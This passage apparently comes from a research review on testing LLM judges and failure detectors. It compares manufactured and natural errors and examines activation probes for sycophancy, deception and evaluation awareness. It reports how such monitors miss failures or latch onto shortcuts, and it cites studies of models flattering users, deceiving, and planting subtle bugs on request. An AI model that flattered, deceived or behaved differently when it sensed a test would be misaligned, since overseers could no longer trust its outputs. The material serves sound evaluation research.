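A judge should lower its score when an answer gets worse and keep it the same when only irrelevant details change. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that measures these two behaviours separately. The tool makes some changes that should lower the score, such as adding an unsupported claim or removing required content, and others that shouldn't affect it, such as rewording the judge's instructions or reordering the rubric. A separate model checks that most changes do what they should. The tool also repeats the judgement on unchanged items to measure how much the verdict varies by chance.

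The table shows results for three judges on two tasks. The judges score MT-Bench conversations from 1 to 10 and decide whether answers to GSM8K's school mathematics problems are correct. Moonshot's Kimi K3 generated the changes.

| Judge | MT-Bench: verdict changed by irrelevant edits | MT-Bench: damage detected | GSM8K: verdict changed by irrelevant edits | GSM8K: damage detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
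| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.7% | 65.4% | 0.7% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2% | 68.9% | 0.6% | 67.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.4% | 53.0% | 3.6% | 9.2% |

On MT-Bench, Gemma was the least affected by irrelevant edits but also the least likely to detect real damage. A judge that gave every answer the same score would be unaffected by irrelevant edits too, so neither figure means much without the other. Accuracy on unchanged items can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Luna judged 96% of the GSM8K answers correctly but detected only 54.9% of the damage, though some of that damage may not have mattered for the task, since broken formatting doesn't make a mathematical answer wrong.

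The MT-Bench settings in the tool's demonstration also set a lower threshold for detecting damage than for reacting to an irrelevant edit. Any fall in the score counts as detecting damage, but a one-point change doesn't count as a reaction to an irrelevant edit. A judge whose scores vary slightly by chance would get credit for some damage it hadn't noticed. Using the same threshold for both would avoid this.

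Users of the tool must state in advance whether each change should affect the verdict, and the answer can depend on the rubric. In the demonstration, the tool's planning model left out changes in length because the rubric rewarded depth. The tool's standard list treats a change in expressed confidence as irrelevant. That is reasonable for a correct answer, but a false statement is arguably worse when it is stated with certainty than when it is hedged, so a judge that checks for confident errors should probably react to the difference.

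Two studies interpreted the same test in opposite ways because the expected result was unclear. Ye and colleagues planted faulty reasoning in an answer and reported that judges kept their verdicts in 92% to 98% of cases, which the study counted as robustness. Lukassen and colleagues reused the data and argue that the verdict should have changed, because the fault was in the better of the two answers and made the other one better. If they are right, the high figures mean that judges overlooked the faulty reasoning. But the answer with the faulty reasoning might still be the clearer of the two, so someone would need to compare the edited pairs before deciding which verdict was right.

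Detection rates also depend on the model that creates the flaws. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected 67.6% of the damage when Kimi K3 introduced it, but only 48.6% when Qwen3.8-Max did. Across all comparisons in *MAWILE*, switching between the two generators changed detection rates by an average of 7.5 percentage points, but reactions to irrelevant edits by only 0.5. An evaluator who compares two judges should therefore test both on the same flawed texts.

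## Comparison studies: manufactured failures against natural ones

Most experiments on judges use flaws that researchers planted, so the detection rates may not hold for natural failures. Few studies have tested the same detector on both kinds, and their results range from good transfer to almost none. One reason for this range is that a manufactured set can contain shortcuts that natural outputs lack.

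### Answer length as a shortcut

On Turner's website, TurnTrout, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja reported shortcuts in HaluEval, a benchmark of false answers that ChatGPT wrote on request. In the question-answering part, most right answers had fewer than 25 characters, while false ones most often had around 50. A rule that marks every answer longer than 27 characters as false is right 93.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for GPT-3.5, which judged the content. The best length rules for the dialogue and summary parts were right 82.6% and 67.4% of the time, though their published cut-offs of 284 and 100 characters suggest that Turner and Kurzeja may have swapped the two parts.

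The rule still fails on some pairs. For the question about the Royal Spa Centre, the right answer, "Conservative", and the false answer, "Labour Party", both have 12 characters.

A judge given only instructions has no evidence that HaluEval's false answers are longer, and GPT-3.5's low score suggests that it didn't use length. The shortcut is a greater risk for a detector trained on HaluEval or a judge shown examples from it, because either could learn to label longer answers false and score highly without checking the facts.

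One reply is that natural hallucinations also tend to be longer, so length carries some real information. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) had two open models answer questions from three standard datasets, without asking for mistakes. Simple measures, such as the mean and spread of answer length over several attempts, often matched or beat established detectors, including semantic entropy, which measures how much several answers differ in meaning.

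Some of this effect may not come from false statements, however. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal is usually longer than a name or a date. Labelling can also create a link with length. Many earlier studies labelled an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference, was below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" matches on one of its six words and scores 2/7, or about 0.29, so this method labels a correct answer a hallucination because it is a full sentence.

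Overlap labels can make a detector look much better than it is. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One detector, which measures how uncertain a model was about its own words, had an AUROC of 0.852 on one model and dataset with the overlap labels, but 0.584 when GPT-4o mini judged correctness. A natural set can therefore have a length shortcut too.

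Length may help identify failures in both kinds of set, but how much it helps and the best cut-off can differ. The HaluEval rule would mark the correct answer "The capital of France is Paris" as false because it has 30 characters. Evaluators can check for over-reliance on length by scoring a length-only rule on each set. If the rule does much better on the manufactured set, a detector trained on that set will probably rely too heavily on length.

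### Machine style and false news

Detectors can also use authorship as a shortcut. *Lost in Speech* (Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 12,013 news texts in English, Russian and Kazakh. The true texts are articles from Kazakhstani news sites. The false ones are versions of those articles that language models rewrote to include fabrications, contradictions or misleading changes of context. Because only the false texts are machine-written, a detector could score well by recognising machine prose.

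The team trained two text classifiers, ReMBERT and mDeBERTa, to assess a text without its source article or any other evidence. They then measured how often each classifier flagged four groups of Russian texts. Two groups were human-written: 290 true original articles and 290 stories that a professional fact-checking organisation had found to be false. The other two were the benchmark's false versions and a new set of rewrites, made by instructing Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to reword the 290 original articles without adding errors.

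| Russian texts | Flagged by ReMBERT | Flagged by mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| True, human-written | 35.2% | 22.1% |
| False, human-written | 100% | 96.2% |
| True, rewritten by a model | 100% | 58.6% |
| False, rewritten by a model | 98.6% | 89.3% |

Rewording the true articles raised the share that ReMBERT flagged from 35.2% to 100%. ReMBERT could not distinguish true from false model-written text. mDeBERTa relied less on style, but its flag rates for false and true texts differed by 74 percentage points for human writing and only 31 for model writing.

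Yet both detectors did at least as well on the real false news as on the manufactured benchmark. ReMBERT's F1 score, averaged over the true and false classes, was 0.819 on the real Russian set and 0.786 on the manufactured one. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of flaws caught.

Both results can be true because the real set contains almost no machine prose. If true and false items are both human-written, a detector's reaction to machine style can't affect its score. The 0.819 comes entirely from the first two rows of the table, where ReMBERT flagged all 290 false stories but also about 102 of the 290 true articles.

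It is less clear how a detector without evidence recognised the false stories. It may have learned something about how people write false news, or it may have picked up on differences in source and register, which Aristombayeva and colleagues acknowledge. A detector that flagged anything unlike a Kazakhstani news article would flag both the false stories and the faithful rewrites, which is ReMBERT's pattern. Translation also complicates the Kazakh results, because 225 of the 290 false stories are machine translations from Russian, while the true articles are originals.

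Despite its good score on real data, ReMBERT would be useless for checking a chatbot, because it would probably flag nearly all of the chatbot's sound answers, which are machine prose too. The sound and flawed examples in "real" data therefore both have to match the outputs that the detector will check. Persona prompting avoids this particular shortcut, treating machine prose as a sign of failure, if the same model writes as both the deficient and the competent persona.

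Evaluators can test for shortcuts by withholding the evidence needed to identify the flaw. *Fact over Fiction* edited errors into English translations of Sinhala text, then trained one detector on the translations with their sources and another on the translations alone. The English-only detector reached an AUROC of 0.850, so the edits were often detectable without the source. The detector with sources reached 0.970. It flagged 4.5% of faithful translations when given the right source and 100% when they were paired with the source of another sentence, so it was comparing the two texts even though it could have relied on traces in the English.

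### Planted and genuine errors in peer reviews

*HalluPeer* tests more directly whether detectors trained on manufactured errors catch natural ones. It used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to rewrite sentences in human-written reviews so that they made false claims about the paper, such as a wrong number or an invented comparison, and then trained detectors on the results. The detector that caught all 20 genuine hallucinations in authentic reviews for the NeurIPS conference was a version of Qwen3-32B trained on planted errors in reviews for another conference, ICLR. Only about 7% of its flags were right.

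Low prevalence explains much of the low share of correct flags, but the false-alarm rate of 22.1% is also higher than on the benchmark. When the team trained and tested the detector on NeurIPS reviews with planted errors, it caught 85% of the flawed reviews, and 96% of its flags were correct. About half of those reviews were flawed, so its false-alarm rate must have been around 4%.

Part of the increase may come from changing conferences, since the ICLR-trained version also did slightly worse on the NeurIPS benchmark (an F1 of 0.86, against 0.90). Another likely cause is that the benchmark's sound reviews are unusually clean. To avoid planting errors in reviews that already had some, the team kept only reviews that agreed with the meta-review, in which a senior reviewer sums up the assessment. Many ordinary reviews would have failed this filter. When the team inspected 200 flagged passages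 from authentic reviews, they also found false alarms where the reviewer was quoting an exaggerated, unsupported claim from the paper.

A detector might also learn the style of the model that planted the errors. To test this, the team had Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B plant errors in new test sets. The F1 for detecting errors changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, whereas the older detectors in *TADDLE* stopped giving useful information when the generator changed. The detector had evidently learned more than Qwen's style, but it could still have learned a more general machine style, because all three generators put model-written sentences into human-written reviews.

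The authentic reviews are better evidence against that explanation. A detector that flagged the same number of reviews at random would have caught about 5 of the 20 hallucinations. However, some reviewers may have used a language model to write their reviews. If those reviews contained most of the hallucinations, machine style would have helped the detector on the authentic set too.

*HalluPeer* thus gives fairly good evidence that training on manufactured errors can help a detector find natural ones. But the benchmark was a poor guide to false alarms, and a team that used it to plan how many flags people would have to read would have greatly underestimated the number.

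### One known error or several unknown ones

*OptArgus* uses three sets to test detectors of errors in optimisation programs, which turn a written problem into mathematics and code. The clean set has 484 correct programs. The injected set has 1,266 programs, each with one planted error, such as changing a requirement for exactly two items to at most two. For the natural set, 13 models wrote a program for each of the 484 problems, and experts labelled all 6,292 results. The study compares OptArgus, which sends each program to several specialised checkers, with a detector that makes one call to a language model.

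| Set and measure | Single call | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: programs with no error reported | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| Injected: first finding in the right category | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Injected: first finding of the exact type | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| Natural: F1 for detecting any error | 0.521 | 0.617 |
| Natural: average F1 over four categories | 0.382 | 0.512 |

OptArgus did better on every measure, so the injected set correctly predicted which detector would do better on natural errors. This is weak support for transfer, because there are only two detectors and the team built one of them to improve on the other.

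The table doesn't directly show whether either detector did worse on natural errors, because each set has its own measures, and an F1 of 0.617 can't be compared with a hit rate of 76.7%. But the published counts allow a rough check. Among the natural programs, experts found variable definition errors in 1,126, code errors in 675, constraint errors in 571 and objective errors in 92. A program can have errors in several categories, so the number of flawed programs is between 1,126 and 2,464, or 18% to 39% of the set.

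OptArgus must have flagged at least 76.7% of the injected errors, because it has to report an error to categorize it correctly. On the clean set, it wrongly flagged 14.7% of programs. If both rates had carried over to the natural set, its F1 would have been at least 0.63 with the fewest possible flawed programs and at least 0.77 with the most, but it was 0.617. OptArgus therefore missed more errors or raised more false alarms on natural programs, although the drop in performance could be small. For the single-call detector, the same calculation gives too wide a range to tell whether performance dropped.

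A program with several errors is easier for a detector to flag, because there are more errors to catch, but harder to diagnose, because the detector has to name every category involved. Single-error sets can therefore understate how well a detector flags flawed outputs and overstate how well it diagnoses them.

Injected and natural errors also differ in their mix of types. The study's classification lists 18 types each of variable and objective error, and the team planted as many of these types as they could. In natural programs, variable errors were twelve times as common as objective errors, so an evaluator would need to reweight the injected results before using them to predict a score on natural programs.

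### When matching errors was not enough

Evaluators might hope to solve the transfer problem by making planted errors look exactly like natural ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, came close with four-digit multiplication. They examined the mistakes small models made in worked solutions and wrote a program to reproduce them. For example, half of the errors the program put into additions were wrong carries, and others changed one or two digits.

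They checked the match on 100 natural errors from each of three models. For each error, they generated 10,000 planted errors at the same step and looked for an exact copy. They found one for 95.3% to 99.0% of the errors, depending on the model. This test is generous because one copy in 10,000 was enough, but many matches were much more frequent. In about 70% of the Qwen2.5-Math cases, the program produced the model's exact error more than 15% of the time.

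Wu and colleagues then trained the models on solutions in which a planted error was followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. After training, they tested whether each model detected an error at the end of a partial solution. The natural errors came from a copy of the model trained only on correct solutions.

Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters, recognised 83% of planted multiplication errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5-Math recognised 100% of the planted errors and 78% of the natural ones, but it corrected 99% of the planted errors and only 40% of the natural ones. On small Sudoku puzzles, it recognised 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones, although the team hadn't measured how closely the planted Sudoku errors matched natural ones.

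The likely explanation is where the errors occur. The program put errors at random steps, most of which the model could calculate correctly. A natural error occurs at a step that is hard for the model, so the model may make the same mistake again when it checks that step. In a quarter of the cases where Qwen failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the original wrong step. Two errors with identical text can therefore differ in how easily a particular model notices them.

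This was a training experiment on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and it doesn't show that injected errors are a poor test for a separate judge. A stronger model, or a calculator, could handle the steps Gemma failed on. The result is most relevant when a model checks its own work, or when the judge and the generator are similar enough that the same steps are hard for both. In those cases, the model doing the checking could score well on injected errors and still have a serious weakness.

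The team also tried prompting language models to insert more realistic errors, which is closer to persona prompting. In early experiments, the models often announced the mistake or made an implausible one. These attempts failed because the label quality was poor, before the team could test transfer.

### Translations that ignore the source

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, describe a case where manufactured errors hardly resembled natural ones. An earlier team had replaced some words in good translations and trained a detector to find the replacements. The altered translations read fluently and stayed close to the original, but natural hallucinations can be far more extreme. For example, a system translated a German complaint that bus and underground tickets were too expensive, especially in Stockholm, as a description of a hotel in the centre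 of Stockholm, near the train station.

Guerreiro and colleagues ran several detectors on about 1.3 million ordinary German-to-English translations. Professional translators then labelled 3,415 of the most suspicious ones and found 294 hallucinations, 1,073 lesser errors and 2,048 correct translations. The detector trained on replaced words was among the worst, and the vast majority of the translations it flagged were correct. The best method that didn't need a reference translation used the translation system's confidence in its output.

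The detector's training is a plausible reason it did worse than most of the others. It had learned to look for substituted words, so it may have flagged legitimate synonyms and paraphrases, and it had probably never seen a translation as detached from its source as the one about the hotel. Natural hallucinations are so rare that any detector would raise many false alarms on this set, but the other detectors faced the same set, so rarity can't explain the difference. The definition of hallucination doesn't explain it either. The team didn't count mistranslated names as hallucinations, and word replacement might have taught the detector to find them. But the team did count them as lesser errors, and most of the detector's flags were on translations with no error at all.

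Changing the conditions instead of the text doesn't guarantee transfer either. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) distinguishes natural hallucinations from semi-natural ones, which appear when someone slightly alters the source, for example by misspelling a word. Some researchers have used semi-natural hallucinations because natural ones are rare. Others have tested systems on unfamiliar subjects, where errors are also more common. One rule from that work flags translations that share almost no text with the reference. When Guerreiro and colleagues applied it to their 1.3 million ordinary translations, it flagged two.

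The critique applies to one way of making errors, and better methods might avoid it. The training data for *Fact over Fiction* includes English rewrites sampled with high randomness, to imitate translations that drift from the source. Its detector flagged between 51 and 433 of 1,485 sentences from eight real translation systems. Nobody labelled those translations, so the share of correct flags is unknown. The paper warns that cut-offs tuned on its balanced data will flag too many real translations.

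### Artificial and accidental bugs in software

Software researchers have studied this question for longer, and their labels are better because a failing test can confirm a bug without a human reader. They often use mutants, which are copies of a program with one small change, such as "less than" replaced by "less than or equal to". If a set of tests catches many mutants, they assume it will also catch many real bugs.

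Just and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, checked this assumption with 357 real faults from five open-source programs. They found that test sets that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults. Larger test sets run more code and so could catch more of both, but the correlation remained after they accounted for how much code the tests ran. They also reported some inherent limitations of mutants.

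This is good evidence for using mutants to compare test sets, but not for using them to predict what share of real faults the tests will catch. Mutants also have an advantage over persona-prompted errors. A fixed rule makes the change, so there is no instruction to fail that could leave traces in the rest of the program.

Faults that people plant by hand may be less representative of real faults than mutants are. Andrews and colleagues (2005) found that mutants were similar to real faults, while hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. Someone who plants a bug will probably try to hide it, unlike a programmer who makes a mistake. Testing on manufactured faults can therefore underestimate a detector's performance as well as overestimate it.

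In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with bugs written by a language model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 control of a software project and asked it either to introduce a subtle bug that would make an existing test fail or to add a new feature without breaking anything. In the second case, they kept the result if a test failed anyway. These accidental bugs are semi-natural because the team asked the model to keep changing the code until a test failed.

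The table compares both kinds with SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of problems from real projects. The last three rows show how often each model fixed the bug.

| | Real projects | Deliberate bugs | Accidental bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed, on average | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Length of the change, in tokens | 394 | 435 | 4,376 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.7% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
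| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 13.4% | 18.5% |

Whether the accidental or the deliberate bugs were harder to fix depended on the model. The accidental ones were harder for Claude and GPT-5, and the deliberate ones were harder for GPT-4o.

Sonwane and colleagues argue that accidental bugs are more realistic because their mix of types is closer to that of bugs in human-written code. Most of the deliberate bugs involved inconsistent program state or data that several parts of a program had changed by mistake. But the prompt for deliberate bugs suggested these kinds, including "shared reference issues with mutable objects", so the narrow range may reflect this prompt more than deliberate bugs in general.

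The deliberate bugs are closer in size to the real problems. The accidental changes are about ten times as long, partly because they include the whole new feature. The best choice depends on what the evaluator wants to imitate. Accidental bugs seem a better model of what a coding agent does when it adds a feature, while SWE-bench mostly contains small, local problems from human projects.

The team also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on successful repairs. It solved 49.9% of SWE-bench Verified after initial training. Further training on repairs of deliberate bugs left this score unchanged, but the same amount of training on repairs of accidental bugs raised it to 51.9%. The gain is about ten problems out of 500 and could be partly chance. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the same training on accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%. The experiment is weak evidence that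 accidental bugs make better training data, and the team did not test whether either kind is better for evaluating a detector.

### Conditions that go with good transfer

Transfer was best when the manufactured errors were of the same kind and size as the natural ones. A false claim in a peer review is often one wrong sentence among many sound ones, which an edit can reproduce well, but replacing a word can't reproduce a translation that ignores its source. An evaluator has to read some natural failures first to know which case applies.

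It also helps if the sound and flawed texts have the same author and similar lengths. Otherwise, a detector may score well by recognising machine style or counting characters. If the detector is normally given the evidence it needs, evaluators can check for this by removing that evidence, since a detector that still does well must be using something else.

The judge should not share the weaknesses that caused the natural errors. Planted errors can't test for this if they occur at steps the judge reliably gets right, even if their wording closely matches that of natural errors. A judge from a different model family may reduce this risk, but models from different families can make the same mistakes, so that judge also needs to be tested on natural errors.

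Comparisons seem to transfer from manufactured to natural failures better than rates do. Mutants were useful for ranking test sets, and the two detectors ranked in the correct order on the injected optimisation errors. False-alarm rates and cut-offs transferred poorly, but this matters less because evaluators can measure false alarms on ordinary outputs.

These conditions are tentative because the studies differ in many ways and none varied one condition while holding the others fixed. Most also made errors by editing text or code. The closest method to persona prompting was an instruction to plant subtle bugs, and that experiment measured repair rather than detection. A direct test would have one model write answers under deficient personas, competent personas and an ordinary prompt. People would label all the answers without knowing which prompt produced them, and the same judge would score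 them all. Comparing the judge's sensitivity to requested and unrequested flaws of each type would show how far a persona-prompted set can be trusted for that model and task.

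## Measurements inside the model: instructed and uninstructed behaviour

Unlike the detectors discussed so far, which examine finished text, some detectors examine the internal state of the model that writes it. Persona prompts create an extra problem for these detectors. Suppose one model writes that watching a lunar eclipse requires certified glasses because its prompt told it to get the advice wrong, and another writes the same sentence because it has confused two kinds of eclipse. A judge that sees only the answers can't distinguish them. Internally, the first model is following an instruction and probably has the right answer available, while the second may have neither the instruction nor the right answer. A detector trained on the first model's internal state could learn to recognise the instruction and then miss the second model's error.

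### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations (3,584 numbers in Google's Gemma-2-9B). A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether some behaviour is present. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers first used probes to find out what information a layer contains, and later adapted them to monitor models for safety. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already calculated the activations.

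Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, describe one of the simplest kinds, which needs only two averages:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

Here μ⁺ is the average activation over examples with the behaviour, μ⁻ is the average over examples without it, and θ is the direction from μ⁻ to μ⁺. A new example with activations x gets the score θ·x, which is higher the further x lies in that direction.

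With matched pairs, the subtraction cancels only what the two members share. If one member comes from a deficient persona and the other from a competent one, θ will contain the difference between the two instructions as well as the flaw.

A system prompt that names the behaviour would make detection trivial, so Bajwa and Poesio exclude such prompts from the tokens their probes can use. This is necessary but may not be enough, because a model's activations at each token also depend on earlier tokens. The activations for a reply can therefore still contain information about the excluded prompt.

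Matched pairs can also make a probe's test accuracy misleading if they are split between the training and test sets. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset stored as pairs with opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, a probe at one layer was right 24.4% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Each test example was nearly a copy of a training example with the opposite label, so the probe tended to predict that label. Keeping pairs together raised accuracy at that layer to 56%. An evaluator who ignored the pairing could easily reject a useful layer.

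### Sycophancy with and without a persona

Sycophancy, or agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy, is a useful case because researchers have compared its prompted and unprompted forms. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) wrote system prompts for three sycophantic personas. One agrees out of warmth to keep the peace, one flatters the user to win approval, and one agrees to avoid conflict. They tested Gemma-2-9B on 948 social situations with each persona and with a neutral prompt.

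GPT-4o-mini often failed to identify which of five prompts, including one that discouraged sycophancy, had produced a reply. It was right 57.8% of the time overall, but only 18.7% of the time for the conflict-avoiding persona. From layer 14 onward, probes perfectly distinguished the three personas and the neutral condition from one another. But GPT-4o-mini was given only the reply, while the activations also reflected the system prompt, so the probes may have been identifying the persona's instructions.

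Jain and colleagues tested this with 80 new scenarios that had no persona prompt. A quarter of the scenarios were neutral. In the rest, the pressure came from the situation, such as a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, a chance of promotion or a hostile colleague. The table shows how well probes trained on the persona prompts classified these scenarios.

| What the probe had to distinguish | Guessing | Applied directly | After correction |
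|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of sycophancy, layer 18 | 33% | 35% | 58% |
| Three kinds of sycophancy, layer 22 | 33% | 45% | 82% |
| Three kinds and neutral, layer 18 | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| Three kinds and neutral, layer 22 | 25% | 26% | 50% |

The probes did little or no better than guessing when applied directly to unprompted examples. Jain and colleagues explain that a persona prompt shifts all the activations by about the same amount, whichever persona it describes. A boundary drawn between prompted examples is therefore in the wrong place for unprompted ones. The correction removes the shift by standardising each set of activations with its own average and spread.

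The 82% is encouraging, but it comes from 60 scenarios and the best of six layers. The next best layer reached 65%. The best result on the four-way task was 50%, and that task is closer to what a detector would have to do because it includes cases without any pressure to agree.

The correction would also be harder to apply in a product. It requires the average activations of a set of outputs, and it works best if that set has roughly the same mix of behaviours as the training set. Three quarters of the training examples had a sycophantic persona. If only a few per cent of ordinary outputs are sycophantic, the average activations of ordinary outputs will be close to those of sound outputs, and subtracting them will misplace the boundary again.

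A new probe trained on the persona-free scenarios distinguished the three kinds with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. Jain and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents three modes of sycophancy even without a persona. However, the activations came from the last token of each scenario, before the model had replied, and a promotion and a hostile colleague are different topics, so the probe may have distinguished kinds of social pressure without detecting whether the model would give in.

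A probe can also fail to transfer between two kinds of sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained separate probes for agreement with false facts and agreement with opinions. Each had an average AUROC above 0.90 on its own kind. Testing each probe on the other kind lowered AUROC by 0.06 and 0.07 in Gemma-3-12B, but by 0.22 and 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on both kinds did at least as well as the specialised ones. Transfer is better within the factual kind. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues report that probes trained on one set of factual questions worked well on others. Evaluators should therefore train probes on several kinds of sycophancy, especially since it is hard to predict how similarly a given model represents them.

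The content of the sound examples also matters. In the data Bajwa and Poesio used, a professor states a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant either agrees or gives the right answer. In 29% of the sound examples, the professor is right and the assistant agrees. Those replies read like sycophancy, so a probe that has only learned to detect agreement will misclassify them as sycophantic. Sound examples from a competent persona that always disagrees would not reveal this weakness.

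Deception, like deliberate underperformance, depends on more than the wording of an answer, and research on it also finds incomplete transfer. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) reports that the two forms overlap only partly inside a model, and that probes transfer less well from instructed cases to spontaneous ones than from spontaneous cases to instructed ones.

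### How much depends on the wording of the prompt

Rewording the prompts can change a probe even when the behaviour under study stays the same. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) showed this for evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that it is being tested. Noël wrote six prompts that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use. Combining them gave 36 pairs of prompts around identical tasks, and each pair produced a direction.

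Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Directions from the same pair of prompts, calculated on different halves of the tasks, had a similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs, which were supposed to measure the same thing, had a similarity of only 0.37.

The wording of the prompts also affected conclusions about the models. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between a model's score and its size was +0.94 with one pair of prompts and −0.82 with another. Four models are few for a correlation, but each pair's trend was largely the same on separate halves of the test items, so chance in the choice of items doesn't explain the reversal. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores. Adding models from two other families did not make the comparison reliable.

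Testing on more items would hardly help. Noël estimates reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a repeat of the study would rank the models identically. Reliability with one pair of prompts is 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it to 0.021, while unlimited pairs of prompts would raise it to 0.54. An evaluator who trains a probe on one deficient and one competent persona also has only one pair of prompts, so it would be better to write several personas for the same flaw, train on some and test on the others.

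Prompt format can also distort a probe's results. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied the format of prompts independently of whether they came from a test. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks and failed on free-form prompts. Noël found that a direction containing no information about evaluation could reproduce a substantial part of the published scores, because the test and non-test examples looked so different.

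### A probe that transferred well

Synthetic training data can sometimes produce an adequate probe. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write examples of high-stakes and low-stakes requests. A request is high-stakes if the model's response could have serious consequences, as with medical or investment advice. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B as it processed these texts, then tested them on six other datasets, most of which were natural, including medical records and people's conversations with chatbots.

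The mean AUROC was above 0.91, so the probe ranked a random high-stakes example above a random low-stakes one more than 91% of the time. The probe performed about as well as medium-sized language models trained or prompted for the task, and used roughly a millionth of the computation.

The probe probably transferred well for two reasons. First, whether a request is high-stakes depends mostly on its text, so a synthetic example can be high-stakes even though nobody faces the danger it describes. Whether a reply is sycophantic depends on more than its words, since the same agreement can be honest or not. Second, GPT-4o wrote the examples, while Llama supplied the activations. Llama's input did not include the instructions given to GPT-4o, so the probe could not learn the internal effect of following them.

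Evaluators can copy this arrangement with persona prompts by removing the prompt once the output is finished, then running only the task and the output through the model they want to monitor. This prevents the probe from using the instruction directly, though traces of the instruction remain in the output's wording. But the monitored model is then processing a mistake it didn't make, so the method suits flaws that are visible in the text, such as padding, better than flaws that depend on why the model produced them.

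McKenzie and colleagues' first synthetic examples also relied too heavily on particular words to signal high or low stakes. The team changed the method and filtered out examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily, but some of the problem remained. The probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, then as low-stakes when the team removed the word "emergency".

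An AUROC of 0.91 does not measure how well the probe would perform at a useful cut-off. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. If 2% of requests were high-stakes, slightly under half of that probe's flags would be correct. The test sets were also cleaner than ordinary traffic, because GPT-4o labelled them and the team discarded ambiguous cases. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using probes as a first filter, with a more compute-intensive model checking uncertain cases. They also found that adding as few as 32 examples from the intended setting improved the probe significantly.

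### Errors that the model doesn't recognise

Confident errors may be a harder case than high stakes. A model told to give a false answer often has the true one available, as when the simulated pupils suddenly solved the problem. A probe trained on such answers might learn to detect a mismatch between the answer the model has available and the one it writes, and natural errors may not involve that mismatch.

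*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) supports this concern, arguing that internal signals mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, and only indirectly whether the answer is true. If a false answer comes from the same recall process as a true one, the two can look alike internally, and existing detectors struggle to separate them. A probe could therefore look good on manufactured errors because they leave out these cases.

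Training a detector on natural hallucinations doesn't guarantee that it will transfer either. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that no detector did best across datasets, models and tasks, and that performance failed to carry over even between similar question-answering tasks. The paper attributes this to the detectors learning cues specific to each dataset. The instruction in a persona prompt is therefore one of several shortcuts a probe might learn, and the probe needs testing on natural failures from the task where it will be used.

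### Persona vectors

Some researchers use persona prompts to find a model's internal direction for a trait, called a persona vector. *Neural Transparency* (2025) builds these vectors for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of system prompts for each trait, one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. A small Llama model then answered questions under these prompts, giving 400 responses. GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly each response showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The team kept responses to the prompts asking for the trait only if they scored above 50, and responses to the opposite prompts only if they scored below 50. The vector is the difference between the two groups' activations.

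The ratings replace intended labels with verified ones, so responses that didn't follow the instruction don't add noise to the direction. But the ratings can't separate the trait's effect from the instruction's, because every response that showed the trait also came from a prompt with an instruction to show it.

Researchers commonly validate such a direction by steering, which means adding it to the model's activations and checking whether the behaviour changes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) extracted a sycophancy direction from contrasting examples and confirmed that steering with it could both increase and decrease sycophancy. It then identified the training data that most activated the direction. The paper explains that steering was a necessary check because a difference between two averages is not necessarily something the model uses to make decisions.

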